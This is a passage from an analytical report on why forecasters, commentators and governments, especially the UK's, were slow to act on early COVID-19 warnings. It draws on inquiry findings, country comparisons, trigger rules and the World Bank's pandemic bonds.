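A survey taken in April doesn't show what these experts believed in February. Experts also don't always underestimate risks. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in which only 37 percent came within 50 percent of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven best-case scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. They also cite Tetlock's finding that the experts whom journalists interviewed most often tended to be the most overconfident. Readers in early 2020 may therefore have seen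 more confident predictions, both alarming and reassuring, than the typical specialist would have made.

### Acting on a small probability

Even the best forecasters missed the pandemic's scale, but Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, still blames people who did nothing for waiting for proof. He compares saying "there are currently only ten cases in the US" to saying that an asteroid is still several weeks away.

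Alexander traces this habit to the standards of careful professions. Doctors have often seen promising treatments fail in trials, so they learn to treat an unproven measure as one that does not work. He thinks this is why health agencies advised against masks for years. Someone weighing the benefits and drawbacks, he argues, would have put the chance that masks help at perhaps 80 percent and worn one. He also faults journalists for passing on experts' reassurance without asking how confident the experts were. If they were 90 percent confident, he thinks the headline should have been the 10 percent chance that they were wrong.

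He holds up the journalist Kelsey Piper as a model. On 6 February, she wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but that it might become one, and that officials should stop telling people not to worry. She then advised readers to buy food and other essentials, which was good advice even though her forecast was wrong.

In Alexander's explanation, as in the dual-process account, people have the right number and fail to act on it. But the cause he proposes is a bad rule of reasoning, which a person could follow through hours of deliberation and still do nothing. With a better rule, people could act without needing to feel afraid.

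Alexander's evidence that some people follow the better rule comes from an old survey about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone can later revive them. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12 percent chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15 percent. Alexander infers that the forum's users were better at acting on small probabilities, but they may have paid because they wanted a second life more than the comparison group did.

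The superforecasters' 3 percent forecast is a good test of his argument. In the earlier example of the cost-loss rule, a precaution that cost 1 unit was worth taking at any probability above 4 percent, and a small step such as ordering test kits was worth taking above 0.8 percent. At 3 percent, a government should order the kits and postpone the larger precaution, and at 10 percent it should do both.

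The relevant probability was probably higher than 3 percent, because that figure only covered reaching 200,000 reported cases by 20 March, and an epidemic that passed the mark in April would have been about as harmful. Alexander speaks of a 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe, which would justify doing much more.

Even so, the probability alone does not support his conclusion that a writer in February should have told readers to "definitely stop large gatherings". A ban imposes a burden every week it lasts. If that burden is a quarter of a unit per week and the ban prevents half the harm, a four-week ban is worthwhile at a probability of 10 percent but not at 3 percent. Its value also depends on how much it would achieve in a city with few infections. Alexander estimates neither this effect nor the weekly burden. His argument is strongest for preparations that impose little burden and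 are easy to reverse.

Chivers reached much the same view on UnHerd in April 2020 and applied it to himself. In January he had written an article headlined "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death", a claim that was true but committed him to almost nothing. He thinks incentives explain more than poor reasoning does, because journalists and officials who warn of a danger that has a 10 percent chance of happening usually end up looking foolish.

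### Were the rationalists early?

Alexander and Chivers both praise the rationalist community, a loose network of people, many in the San Francisco Bay Area, who write online about how to reason better. Its best-known forum is LessWrong. If people in this community took precautions well before others did, that would suggest practice in deliberate analysis can move people to act.

The best-known statement of this claim is "Seeing the Smoke", a post that Jacob Falkovich published on his blog Putanumonit on 27 February. He wrote that by early February several rationalists were seriously preparing for a pandemic and cancelling large gatherings. He sold 10 percent of his shares after 17 February and bought respirators and beans. He urged readers to stock up too, and estimated that a month of dry food and disinfectant wipes would cost $100.

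Suppose a household that stocked up on food would eat most of it anyway and waste $10 worth, and that having the food would be worth $500 in a pandemic. Stocking up is then worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent, so even someone who accepted the superforecasters' 3 percent should have done it.

Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, later credited the rationalist community with persuading him that the United Kingdom had to change its policy. His account is evidence that the blogs influenced a powerful reader, but not that they were ahead of other sources, because he already read them and may have paid less attention to people giving the same warning elsewhere.

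The dates do not suggest that the forum was ahead.

| Date | Rationalist community | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Masks sell out in some North American shops |
| 2 February | | The New York Times reports that many leading experts think a pandemic likely |
| 5 February | LessWrong has its second post tagged as being about the virus | |
| 10 February | | Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, declares a health emergency |
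| 25 February | In a LessWrong discussion about cancelling a workshop, the top answer is to wait for confirmed American spread and the first closures | The CDC, the American public health agency, warns that disruption to daily life may be severe; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | | Canada's health minister advises people to store food and medicine |
| 27–28 February | Falkovich publishes "Seeing the Smoke", and it appears on LessWrong the next day | |

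The most prominent call to prepare on LessWrong came three days after the CDC's. In the first week of March, the forum's users posted much more often and sounded more alarmed, just as shoppers across North America were emptying store shelves.

This comparison also has a weakness. It sets one forum against the most worried voices elsewhere, which are easy to find in hindsight. The same newspapers also ran reassuring articles in February. Rationalists may have prepared privately or talked mainly on Twitter, which forum posts would not show. But those who claim that the community was unusually early need to provide the evidence, and so far they have mostly named individuals who turned out to be right. Chivers concedes that survivorship bias may account for part of their record. A reader of Scott Aaronson's blog asked how many of the other unofficial voices were wrong. A fair test would sample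 forum users and similarly educated people who had never visited the forum, and compare when each group first acted.

### The smoke-filled room

Falkovich thinks most people waited because they were afraid of looking strange. He wrote that "the worst thing that could happen" is that others see you acting before you have permission. The title of his post refers to Latané and Darley's 1968 smoke-filled room experiment, and he offered to be the person who gets up first.

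The experimenters watched the students through a one-way mirror, as a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, explains. The two people who were secretly working for them glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. If the student asked them about it, they said "I dunno". Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes Latané and Darley on what followed. Nine of the ten students in this condition stayed for the full six minutes, coughing, rubbing their eyes and opening the window, but did not report the smoke. (Falkovich says that people sat there for 20 minutes.)

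In another version, three real participants sat together. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay well known to rationalists, gives the rates.

| Who was in the room | Smoke reported |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% of groups |
| One participant and two people told to ignore the smoke | 10% |

If three people each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually reported it only 38 percent of the time, which means that they held each other back, although nobody had told them to stay calm.

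This could happen in at least two ways. People may fear embarrassment, as Falkovich believes, or they may treat the others' calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless, which is often a sensible inference. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both seem to have played a part in February 2020. One of Aaronson's readers recalled suggesting at a faculty lunch that a large physics conference should be cancelled. Colleagues laughed, and the head of department accused the reader of fear-mongering. As an example of people relying on others' calm, Falkovich describes an online discussion on 17 February in which most people agreed that share prices ought to be falling, then decided to trust the market over their own judgement. A reader of his post had reasoned the same way, and started buying groceries after reading it.

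The right policy depends on why people follow the crowd. Those who fear ridicule need someone else to act first, while those who trust the crowd's judgement need a reason to think it is badly informed.

Laboratory experiments with smoke may also exaggerate how passive people are. Skeptoid describes a study of street video from three places in which at least one bystander intervened in about 90 percent of conflicts, most often when many people were present. Individuals may still have been inhibited, because if ten bystanders each independently had a 21 percent chance of stepping in, at least one would do so about 90 percent of the time. A fight is also easier to recognise as an emergency than a little smoke or a distant outbreak.

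Conformity would explain why Americans in most states began staying at home within a few days of one another, though the national news that week could also explain it. Conformity may even explain the rationalists' response. Another of Falkovich's readers suggested that the community's advantage was that its members had fellow dissenters and so no longer felt odd. In conformity experiments, having a single ally is often enough for people to disagree with the group.

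### Believing before feeling

A few people have described experiences very close to what the dual-process account predicts. One writer on the rationalist forum recalled seeing a chart in early 2020 that compared the new virus with SARS, and concluding that containment had failed and a catastrophic pandemic was coming. It still felt unlikely, because nothing like it had happened in the writer's lifetime, a few dozen new infections a day did not seem like much, and most people online were talking about other things. The writer came to feel the danger only later, and suddenly. The writer now reports the same split about artificial intelligence, judging a disaster fairly probable while feeling that life will go on as normal.

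Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes a similar experience in *On “armchair epidemiology”* (2020). On 4 February he told a friend that ordinary flu was a much greater risk than the new coronavirus. By the middle or end of the month he accepted and said publicly that millions might die, but he took a few more weeks to become alarmed. He thinks his problem was more emotional than intellectual. He also says he has always taken his cues from respectable authorities and feared ridicule, so his account also supports Falkovich's explanation.

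These accounts show that a person can believe in a danger for weeks before feeling it, but not how common this was. People who noticed this gap in themselves had a reason to write about it, while those who studied the figures and saw no danger, or never looked at them, did not. Some writers may also have misremembered a vague worry in February as a firm belief, which would exaggerate the gap.

One of Aaronson's readers posted a forecast on 9 March, which is better evidence of the reader's thinking at the time than a memory would be. The reader calculated that the United States would have about 3 million deaths if everyone caught the virus and 1 percent died, but this sounded so crazy that the reader predicted 30,000 instead and admitted to "chickening out". The reader later blamed an emotional self that could not accept the analysis. The US toll for 2020 was 379,705, so the gut estimate was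 about 13 times too low and the calculation about 8 times too high. Some of the reader's disbelief was justified, because the calculation left out anything people would do to avoid infection.

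## What government inquiries and country comparisons show

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has produced the most detailed record of how a government decided what to do in early 2020. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, can demand documents and question ministers under oath. By March 2026 she had reported on preparedness, political decisions and healthcare. The report on political decisions contained 19 recommendations, and the UK government replied to them in March 2026.

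### Plans written for influenza

Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) examined the UK's planning up to 21 January 2020. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024) summarises her main criticisms, which were that the government had planned for influenza, that its 2011 strategy was too inflexible for a different virus, and that too many bodies shared the work.

The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it dealt mainly with limiting harm by treating the sick, handing out antiviral drugs and waiting for a vaccine. This approach makes sense for influenza, which spreads quickly and for which manufacturers can adapt an existing vaccine within months. But the strategy gave ministers little to use against a coronavirus with no proven drug or vaccine.

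Rehearsals had already exposed weaknesses. *The UK's public health response to covid-19*, a May 2020 article in the medical journal BMJ, says the government did not make the necessary changes after Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic in 2016. Earlier that year, officials had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that had recently reached South Korea, and asked for a briefing on the country's response.

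The biggest gap was in testing and tracing. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that none of the four UK nations had standing capacity to expand testing or tracing. Public Health England, the agency responsible for outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million for 2019/20. The government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace. That sum covered more than one year and a far larger service, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give an idea of how much had to be built quickly.

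Hallett also found that groupthink often undermined expert advice on preparedness, according to The Independent's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report calls for ‘radical reform’ in pandemic planning* (2024). She recommended bringing in outside "red teams" to challenge the plans. Groupthink differs from the conformity in the smoke-filled room experiment, where people hid their alarm from one another, because planners who all prepare for influenza may not be alarmed at all.

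### What ministers and advisers knew

The UK's scientific advisory group for emergencies, SAGE, first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020. The table shows the advice that SAGE and its modelling subgroup gave up to the lockdown.

| Date | What advisers told the government | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | There is a "realistic probability" that the virus is already spreading steadily in the UK | The crisis committee does not meet in the middle of the month |
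| 2 March | Sustained spread is highly likely; in the worst case, 80 percent of people catch the virus | Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chairs the crisis committee for the first time |
| 3 March | | It publishes a plan to contain, delay, research and mitigate |
| 12 March | Containment has failed | It tells people with a new cough or fever to stay at home for a week, and stops most testing outside hospitals |
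| 13 March | There are several times more cases than previously estimated | |
| 16 March | The current approach could lead to about 250,000 deaths | It advises everyone to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 23 March | Intensive care patients are doubling every three to four days | It orders a lockdown |

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Hallett called February "a lost month". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives several reasons for the lack of urgency. With so little testing, ministers did not realise how far the virus had spread. The health department gave them misleading assurances, and many people believed the UK was well prepared. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on the UK government.

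These reasons are mostly about poor information, but ministers did know about the worst case. If 80 percent of the UK's 67 million people caught the virus and 1 percent of them died, there would be over 500,000 deaths. Even a 5 percent chance of this amounts to about 27,000 expected deaths. Under the cost-loss rule, that is enough to justify buying tests and protective equipment in February, when either would have been cheap compared with a lockdown. The modeller Graham Medley told the Inquiry that advisers first raised the risk of an overwhelmed health service in February, according to openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*.

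The failure to prepare in February is therefore a stronger example of under-response than the date of the lockdown. It fits the dual-process account, because ministers had an alarming number and carried on much as before. But a minister who believed the health department's assurances could have done the same even if their feelings matched their analysis.

### Exponential growth in Downing Street

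East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces one of Hallett's lessons, that governments facing possible exponential growth must act earlier and "harder" than seems ideal. She adds that putting off a decision is a decision not to intervene.

Some leaders found exponential growth hard to grasp. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that Johnson struggled with some scientific concepts and needed to hear them repeatedly. Vallance also recalled that someone on a call with his European counterparts said their country's leader had enormous trouble with exponential curves, and that everyone laughed because it was true in every country.

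The scientists understood the mathematics, but they started from the wrong figures. On 16 March, SAGE thought that British cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later, it put the doubling time of intensive care patients at three to four days. A crisis expected in four weeks at the slower rate would arrive in about 18 days at the faster one.

SAGE's data were also five to seven days old. If infections double every 3.5 days, there are 3.3 times as many as there were six days earlier. This delay alone could explain much of the gap discovered on 13 March, when there turned out to be several times more cases than expected.

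Hospitals have an even longer delay, because people need intensive care about two weeks after they catch the virus. If a lockdown stops infections from rising today, the number of new patients may still double four times, making it 16 times as large. To stay within capacity, the government has to act by the time COVID-19 patients fill about 6 percent of the available beds.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

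Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. In a statement in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, she said this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

The 48 percent comes from a model that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London and elsewhere published in 2021. They fitted a simulation of the epidemic, including outbreaks in care homes, to English records of deaths, hospital patients and test results. When they reran it with earlier restrictions, first-wave deaths fell from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 percent range from 15,900 to 38,400. Even if all the model's assumptions are correct, earlier restrictions might have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

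The estimate's most important assumption is that people would have responded the same way to the measures a week earlier, when fewer people had died. If fear of nearby deaths drove part of the response, an earlier lockdown might have changed behaviour less. The estimate also does not cover later waves, in which some people who escaped infection in the spring may have caught the virus anyway.

The executive summary of Hallett's report said that modelling had "established" the figure. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that this wording overstated the figure's certainty. The regulator had also asked Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College professor who gave the evidence, what the model assumed. He confirmed that it moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas Hallett's summary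 described only an earlier lockdown.

The two scenarios can give very different results. Suppose infections doubled every three days until the government advised people to avoid contact, then every seven days until the lockdown. Moving both steps a week earlier would remove a week of fast growth, leaving a fifth as many infections when the lockdown began. Moving only the lockdown a week earlier, to the day of the advice on 16 March, would remove a week of slower growth and leave half as many. These growth rates are only illustrations, but they suggest that the lockdown Hallett described would have saved fewer lives than the model's figure.

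The correction also means that, to follow the model, the government would have had to advise the whole country to avoid contact on 9 March, when the UK had about 300 confirmed cases. Advisers did not realise how many infections they had missed until four days later. The charge that ministers ignored clear evidence is much stronger for 16 March than for 9 March.

In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, replied that the word "established" had been too definitive and that the Inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics. He stood by the conclusion on timing because Hallett had based it on all the evidence and used the model only as an illustration. He also pointed out that Knock and colleagues' paper had not made clear that they had moved the voluntary measures too.

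Other critics reject the estimate altogether. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A critic on UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 percent. But that figure is the average effect of compulsory orders beyond what people did voluntarily, whereas the British estimate concerns when people cut their contacts. Even if orders added little to voluntary caution, announcing a lockdown a week earlier could still have saved many lives if it had made people cautious sooner.

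Some evidence on timing does not depend on the model. The lockdown began on the same day everywhere in England, but the epidemic was much further advanced in London than in the South West. London had the highest death rate of any English region in the first wave, and the South West had the lowest. London is also more crowded, so timing was not the only difference, but the comparison supports the idea that restrictions save more lives when they begin earlier in an epidemic.

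### The fear of behavioural fatigue

One reason advisers gave for waiting was that the public would get tired. On 9 March, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that if the government acted too early, people would find it hard to keep going through the peak. He made a similar argument on 12 March. The idea became known as "behavioural fatigue".

Nobody has clearly established where the term "behavioural fatigue" came from. The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* quotes Robert West, a member of SPI-B, the group of behavioural scientists that advised SAGE, who said the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B" and did not exist in the scientific literature. Hallett found that having separate behavioural teams in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had led to fragmented advice and a lack of accountability for it, and gave behavioural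 fatigue as an example. The Behavioural Insights Team, one of the teams she names, has warned that attention to the drama in Downing Street may distract from wider failures in how government uses evidence.

According to its minutes for 13 March, ten days before the lockdown, SAGE had some weak evidence that people find quarantine harder to keep up the longer it lasts, and none for social distancing. It called the effect "intuitive", but said this difficulty was no reason to delay measures that the epidemic required.

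Scientists outside government also objected. On 14 March, more than 200 of them, mostly at British universities, published a letter calling for stronger measures at once. By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists had signed another letter, saying that too little was known about behavioural fatigue to base policy on it and asking the government to publish its evidence.

The fear that people would tire of precautions had some basis. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) studied surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020 and found that reported distancing declined over time, though mostly by a small amount and with a partial recovery later, while mask wearing increased. People did tire of the most burdensome precautions, but this happened over months, whereas the British government was deciding whether to wait a week or two.

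Even if people had been certain to tire of restrictions, that would have been a reason to start early, because an earlier lockdown can be shorter. Suppose infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. Starting a week earlier means starting with a fifth as many infections, so reaching the same low level takes about 33 fewer days of restrictions.

Waiting makes more sense if the aim is to let one wave pass through the population at a pace hospitals can manage, because the government would then save its strictest measures for the weeks around the peak. Until mid-March, the British government was trying to slow the epidemic, not stop it. On 13 March, SAGE unanimously agreed that fully suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak once restrictions ended. The forecast was correct, but a second peak might come after hospitals had learned how to treat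 the disease, or after a vaccine. The science writer Philip Ball argues that the scientists should ask themselves why they did not take suppression more seriously. He quotes the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski's view that many countries turned out to have "a wider range of possible futures" than they had considered.

These arguments for delay do not fit the dual-process account well, because advisers reasoned at length about hospital capacity, second peaks and public patience and still concluded that it was better to wait. De Neys thinks that people often use deliberation to defend their intuitions, and the advisers may have been defending an intuitive sense that a lockdown was unthinkable in Britain. The minutes record their reasons but cannot show whether those reasons came first.

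The theory may have contributed to the delay. In a witness statement that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published in 2023, one scientist argued that officials saw the public as part of the problem because they thought people were biased and struggled with complexity and probability. The witness linked this view to the fear that people would tire of restrictions. That fear, like Sunstein's February column, involved a claim about human irrationality that was used to justify holding back.

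### Hindsight and testimony

Most of what is known about these discussions comes from minutes, private messages and participants' memories. The minutes and messages are more reliable, but they have gaps. The Inquiry never obtained about 5,000 WhatsApp messages from Johnson's phone, covering the end of January to early June 2020. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, had deleted hers.

Witnesses who testified in 2023 knew how the epidemic had turned out and had reputations to protect. Scientists may remember their warnings to ministers as clearer than they were, and ministers may remember the advice as less clear than it was. Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings has dismissed the report and complained that the Inquiry did not get statements from "crucial people", according to the BBC.

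Some academics doubt that the Inquiry was impartial. In an open letter, Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, they pointed out that the Inquiry originated in petitions by bereaved families, while people harmed by the restrictions had little opportunity to petition. That imbalance could lead an inquiry to focus more on deaths from too little action than on the harm from too much.

Governments also rarely investigate dangers that came to nothing, so inquiries mostly record warnings that proved right. The UK's review of its response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic is a useful exception. In July 2009, the government's worst case was 65,000 deaths, but 457 people had died by the time Deirdre Hine reviewed the response the following year. Hine thought the response was proportionate, but critics complained about the money spent on vaccines. British officials therefore entered 2020 remembering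 an expensive pandemic that had turned out to be mild, while officials in Taiwan and South Korea had quite different memories.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan had 346 cases of SARS in 2003. Officials sealed a hospital in Taipei with patients and staff inside, and some of them died. Afterwards the government set up a permanent command centre for epidemics, strengthened its quarantine law, built isolation rooms and stockpiled masks. On 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. They activated the command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case, and banned the export of masks on 24 January. The vice president, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had run the health ministry during SARS.

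South Korea had only three cases of SARS, but in 2015 it had 186 cases of MERS, and 38 of those patients died. Doctors took days to identify the first patient, and one man infected about 80 others in and around a crowded emergency department. The government at first refused to name the hospitals involved, which angered the public. It later changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and investigators could trace patients through phone and payment records. It also trained more investigators. In December 2019, Korean specialists rehearsed how they would respond if a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia.

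On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, health officials met about 20 companies at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop tests. Regulators approved the first test eight days later. A large outbreak began in the city of Daegu in mid-February, and the country could soon test more than 10,000 people a day. Daily cases peaked at about 900 at the end of February and fell to around 100 by mid-March, without a national stay-at-home order.

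### Remembered fear and standing capacity

Both countries had frightening memories as well as new laws, staff and laboratories, so neither case can show whether the memories or the preparations mattered more. Other places had different combinations of the two.

| Place | Earlier outbreak | Position in January 2020 | COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 346 SARS cases | Command centre, border checks, mask stockpile | 0.3 |
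| South Korea | 186 MERS cases | Emergency test approval, trained investigators | 17 |
| Canada | 251 SARS cases | National public health agency, neglected stockpile | 410 |
| New Zealand | 1 SARS case | Influenza plan, little tracing capacity | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 4 SARS cases | Influenza plan, little testing capacity | 1,100 |

Canada had more SARS cases in 2003 than any other country outside Asia, and more than 40 deaths. Yet its public health agency kept rating the risk from the new virus as low until mid-March 2020. The experience of SARS was not enough to make the national government act early, though the memory may have been weak outside the Toronto area, where most of the cases were.

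Fear left by SARS, which had killed 299 people in Hong Kong, prompted the public there to act early against COVID-19. In surveys by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, about three-quarters of adults were already wearing masks in the third week of January 2020, and nearly all were by March. Many people distrusted the government after months of protests, and thousands of hospital workers went on strike in early February to demand that it close the border with mainland China. The public responded faster than officials. People feared a specific threat because they remembered what a new coronavirus could do, and they knew which precautions to take.

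New Zealand acted early without that experience. On 23 March, when it had 102 cases and no deaths, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a lockdown that would start two days later. Johnson announced the British lockdown the same day, when the UK had more than 300 deaths. New Zealand was early only relative to its own epidemic. It confirmed its first case on 28 February, four weeks after the UK, and had time to watch Italy's hospitals fill up.

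New Zealand also had little confidence in its own capacity. In 2019, an international index of health security ranked the UK second for pandemic readiness and New Zealand 35th. New Zealand had few intensive care beds and could trace the contacts of only a small number of patients each day, so its ministers could not assume that the health system would cope. In the UK, the belief that the country was well prepared, which Hallett criticises, encouraged ministers to assume that theirs would.

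New Zealand could also close its borders more easily than most countries, but Greece could not and still acted early. A decade of spending cuts had weakened Greek hospitals. On 10 March, with 89 cases and no deaths, the government announced that all schools would close. Fewer than 200 people in Greece had died of COVID-19 by July. The autumn wave was far worse, so acting early once did not guarantee acting early again.

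Existing capacity seems to have had the larger effect on what governments could do, especially in South Korea, which avoided a national lockdown because it could find its cases. But capacity does not explain why New Zealand and Greece acted when they did. Their leaders took the danger seriously because they expected to be overwhelmed, a judgement people can reach through fear, calculation or both.

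### A second delay in the autumn

The four British governments faced the same decision again in autumn 2020, when several of the original excuses no longer applied. Laboratories were testing hundreds of thousands of people a day, and ministers had a plan for a lockdown because they had already carried one out. The harm was also vivid, since tens of thousands of people had died and Johnson had been in intensive care in April.

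The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that England, Wales and Northern Ireland still acted too late or too weakly. SAGE advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown on 21 September, but England's second lockdown began only on 5 November. The inquiry concluded that an earlier lockdown might have made the November one shorter or unnecessary. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose them. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures, and its cases rose more slowly.

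Influenza plans and missing tests cannot explain this second delay. Neither can a simple lack of experience or of vivid harm, as the dual-process account would suggest. The account could still hold if a quiet summer had made people feel safe, or if the cost of closing businesses was vivid and immediate while the deaths were weeks away. But the political risk of new closures explains the delay at least as well, since ministers had promised a return to normal and many people had lost income in the spring.

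In March 2020, missing information and plans for the wrong disease probably mattered more than politics. The UK's four governments had leaders from different parties, yet all of them locked down on the same day. The other three governments' reliance on London can explain the shared date, but Johnson's dislike of restrictions cannot. When the four governments made more of their own decisions in the autumn, their timing diverged.

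The Inquiry found that by spring 2021 all four governments had learned from the earlier lockdowns. When the Delta variant appeared, they postponed lifting restrictions so that the vaccination programme could reach more people. This decision was also easier because they only had to keep existing rules for a few more weeks and could say what they were waiting for.

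## Rules and funds that act before harm is visible

In autumn 2020, British ministers had tests, a plan for a lockdown and fresh memories of the spring, and they still hesitated. A government that expects to hesitate can adopt a trigger rule, which commits it in advance to take a stated action when a stated signal appears. Those who write the rule can weigh consequences and probabilities in calm conditions, and whoever applies it later does not have to feel alarmed to act.

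Such a rule should help if any of several explanations for the delay is right. If analysis rarely moves people to act during a crisis, they can do the analysis beforehand, when they don't yet have to give anything up. Officials who fear blame can point to a rule that others approved, and people who look to one another for permission all receive it at the same time. But a rule cannot make up for missing information, since someone still has to detect the signal.

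Warnings often achieve little when no rule ties them to action. About 260,000 people died in a food crisis in Somalia. Analysts had begun warning of it in the second half of 2010, but aid increased sharply only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011.

### The parts of a trigger rule

A complete rule has a signal, a threshold, an action, someone with the authority to act, and an end date. The German parliament wrote all five into its "emergency brake" law of April 2021.

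| Part | Germany's emergency brake |
|---|---|
| Signal | New reported infections per 100,000 residents over seven days, in each district |
| Threshold | Above 100 on three days in a row |
| Action | Limits on private gatherings, closure of many shops and venues, a night curfew |
| Authority | Federal law, which left districts no choice |
| End date | After five working days below 100 in the district; 30 June 2021 for the whole law |

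The law took effect during Germany's third wave, long after the harm was visible. Infections peaked at about the same time, while vaccination was speeding up and the weather was getting warmer, so the law's own contribution is hard to estimate.

Gradual dangers need a different signal, such as the total change since a fixed starting year. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) reports David Rejeski's estimate that changes slower than about 2 to 3 percent a year tend to escape political and public attention. Yet something that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. That growth might never trigger a rule based on yearly change, but it would eventually trigger one based on total change. Fixing the starting year also prevents the baseline from shifting.

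### The price of an earlier threshold

Suppose a health agency sends an emergency team when an outbreak reaches 800 cases, and is considering a threshold of 100 instead. The lower threshold would send the team three doublings earlier, which is nine days if cases double every three days. But many outbreaks die out between 100 and 800 cases, so the team would make more unnecessary trips.

In this invented example, each trip costs 1 unit, and an epidemic's harm is proportional to its size when the team arrives.

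| | Act at 100 cases | Act at 800 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks that reach the threshold | 20 | 4 |
| Outbreaks that would become large epidemics | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 18 | 2 |
| Cost of all trips | 20 | 4 |
| Harm from the two epidemics | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 80 = 160 |
| Total | 40 | 164 |

The lower threshold causes nine times as many false alarms but costs about a quarter as much overall. Its 16 extra trips prevent 140 units of harm, so it is the better choice as long as a trip costs less than 8.75 units. The agency might therefore send a team at 100 cases but wait longer before closing schools. The advantage would be smaller if the team could only slow the epidemic or did not yet know how the disease spread.

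The threshold should be even lower when reporting is delayed. If reports are six days old and cases double every three days, an agency that wants to act at 400 cases has to act when reports show 100.

Olson also cites a European Environment Agency review of 88 slow-moving problems, in which only four warnings were genuine false alarms. The review may have included mainly warnings that people still remembered, but if such a low rate of false alarms is typical, agencies are probably waiting for more proof than the cost-loss rule requires.

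### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after donors had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa. According to WHO estimates cited by the Center for Global Development, a research institute, an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later, and $490 million one month after that.

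The facility had a cash fund, which a steering body could spend as it saw fit. From July 2017 it also had up to $425 million of insurance, most of it in bonds. Bond investors earned interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they lost some or all of their money, which went to the response in the world's poorest countries.

Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said in 2017 that when Ebola next appeared, cash would go out "with the first case", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The insurance required much more than one case. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

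- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- more than one country with at least 20 deaths
- confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- exponential growth in total cases across the borrowing countries, as calculated by the company AIR Worldwide.

The date the 12 weeks ended comes from Artemis, a trade publication. The early death counts come from WHO, and the later dates and case counts come from the World Bank's fact sheet and its *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020).

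| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The outbreak officially begins for the purposes of the bonds |
| 1 February 2020 | China has more than 250 deaths |
| End of February | Iran has more than 20 deaths |
| 23 March | The 12-week wait ends |
| 31 March | The outbreak first meets the growth condition; the poorest countries have 4,653 cases |
| 16 April | AIR Worldwide's report confirms the growth |
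| 24 April | The poorest countries have 35,195 cases |
| 27 April | The steering body allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 30 September | All the money has been transferred |

Reported cases in the poorest countries rose 7.6-fold between 31 March and 24 April, or nearly three doublings. Some of that rise reflects wider testing. Even so, by the time the money came, the outbreak was several times larger than when the conditions for payment were met, and 17 weeks had passed since it began.

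The growth condition caused much of the delay. Conor Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, explains in *The future of pandemic financing* that it required new cases to accelerate over a 12-week period. A longer period is more reliable because early case counts fluctuate, but an epidemic can double many times during the wait. AIR Worldwide then needed two weeks of data for the calculation. China also borrows from the Bank, so its falling case numbers in late February and March may have hidden growth elsewhere.

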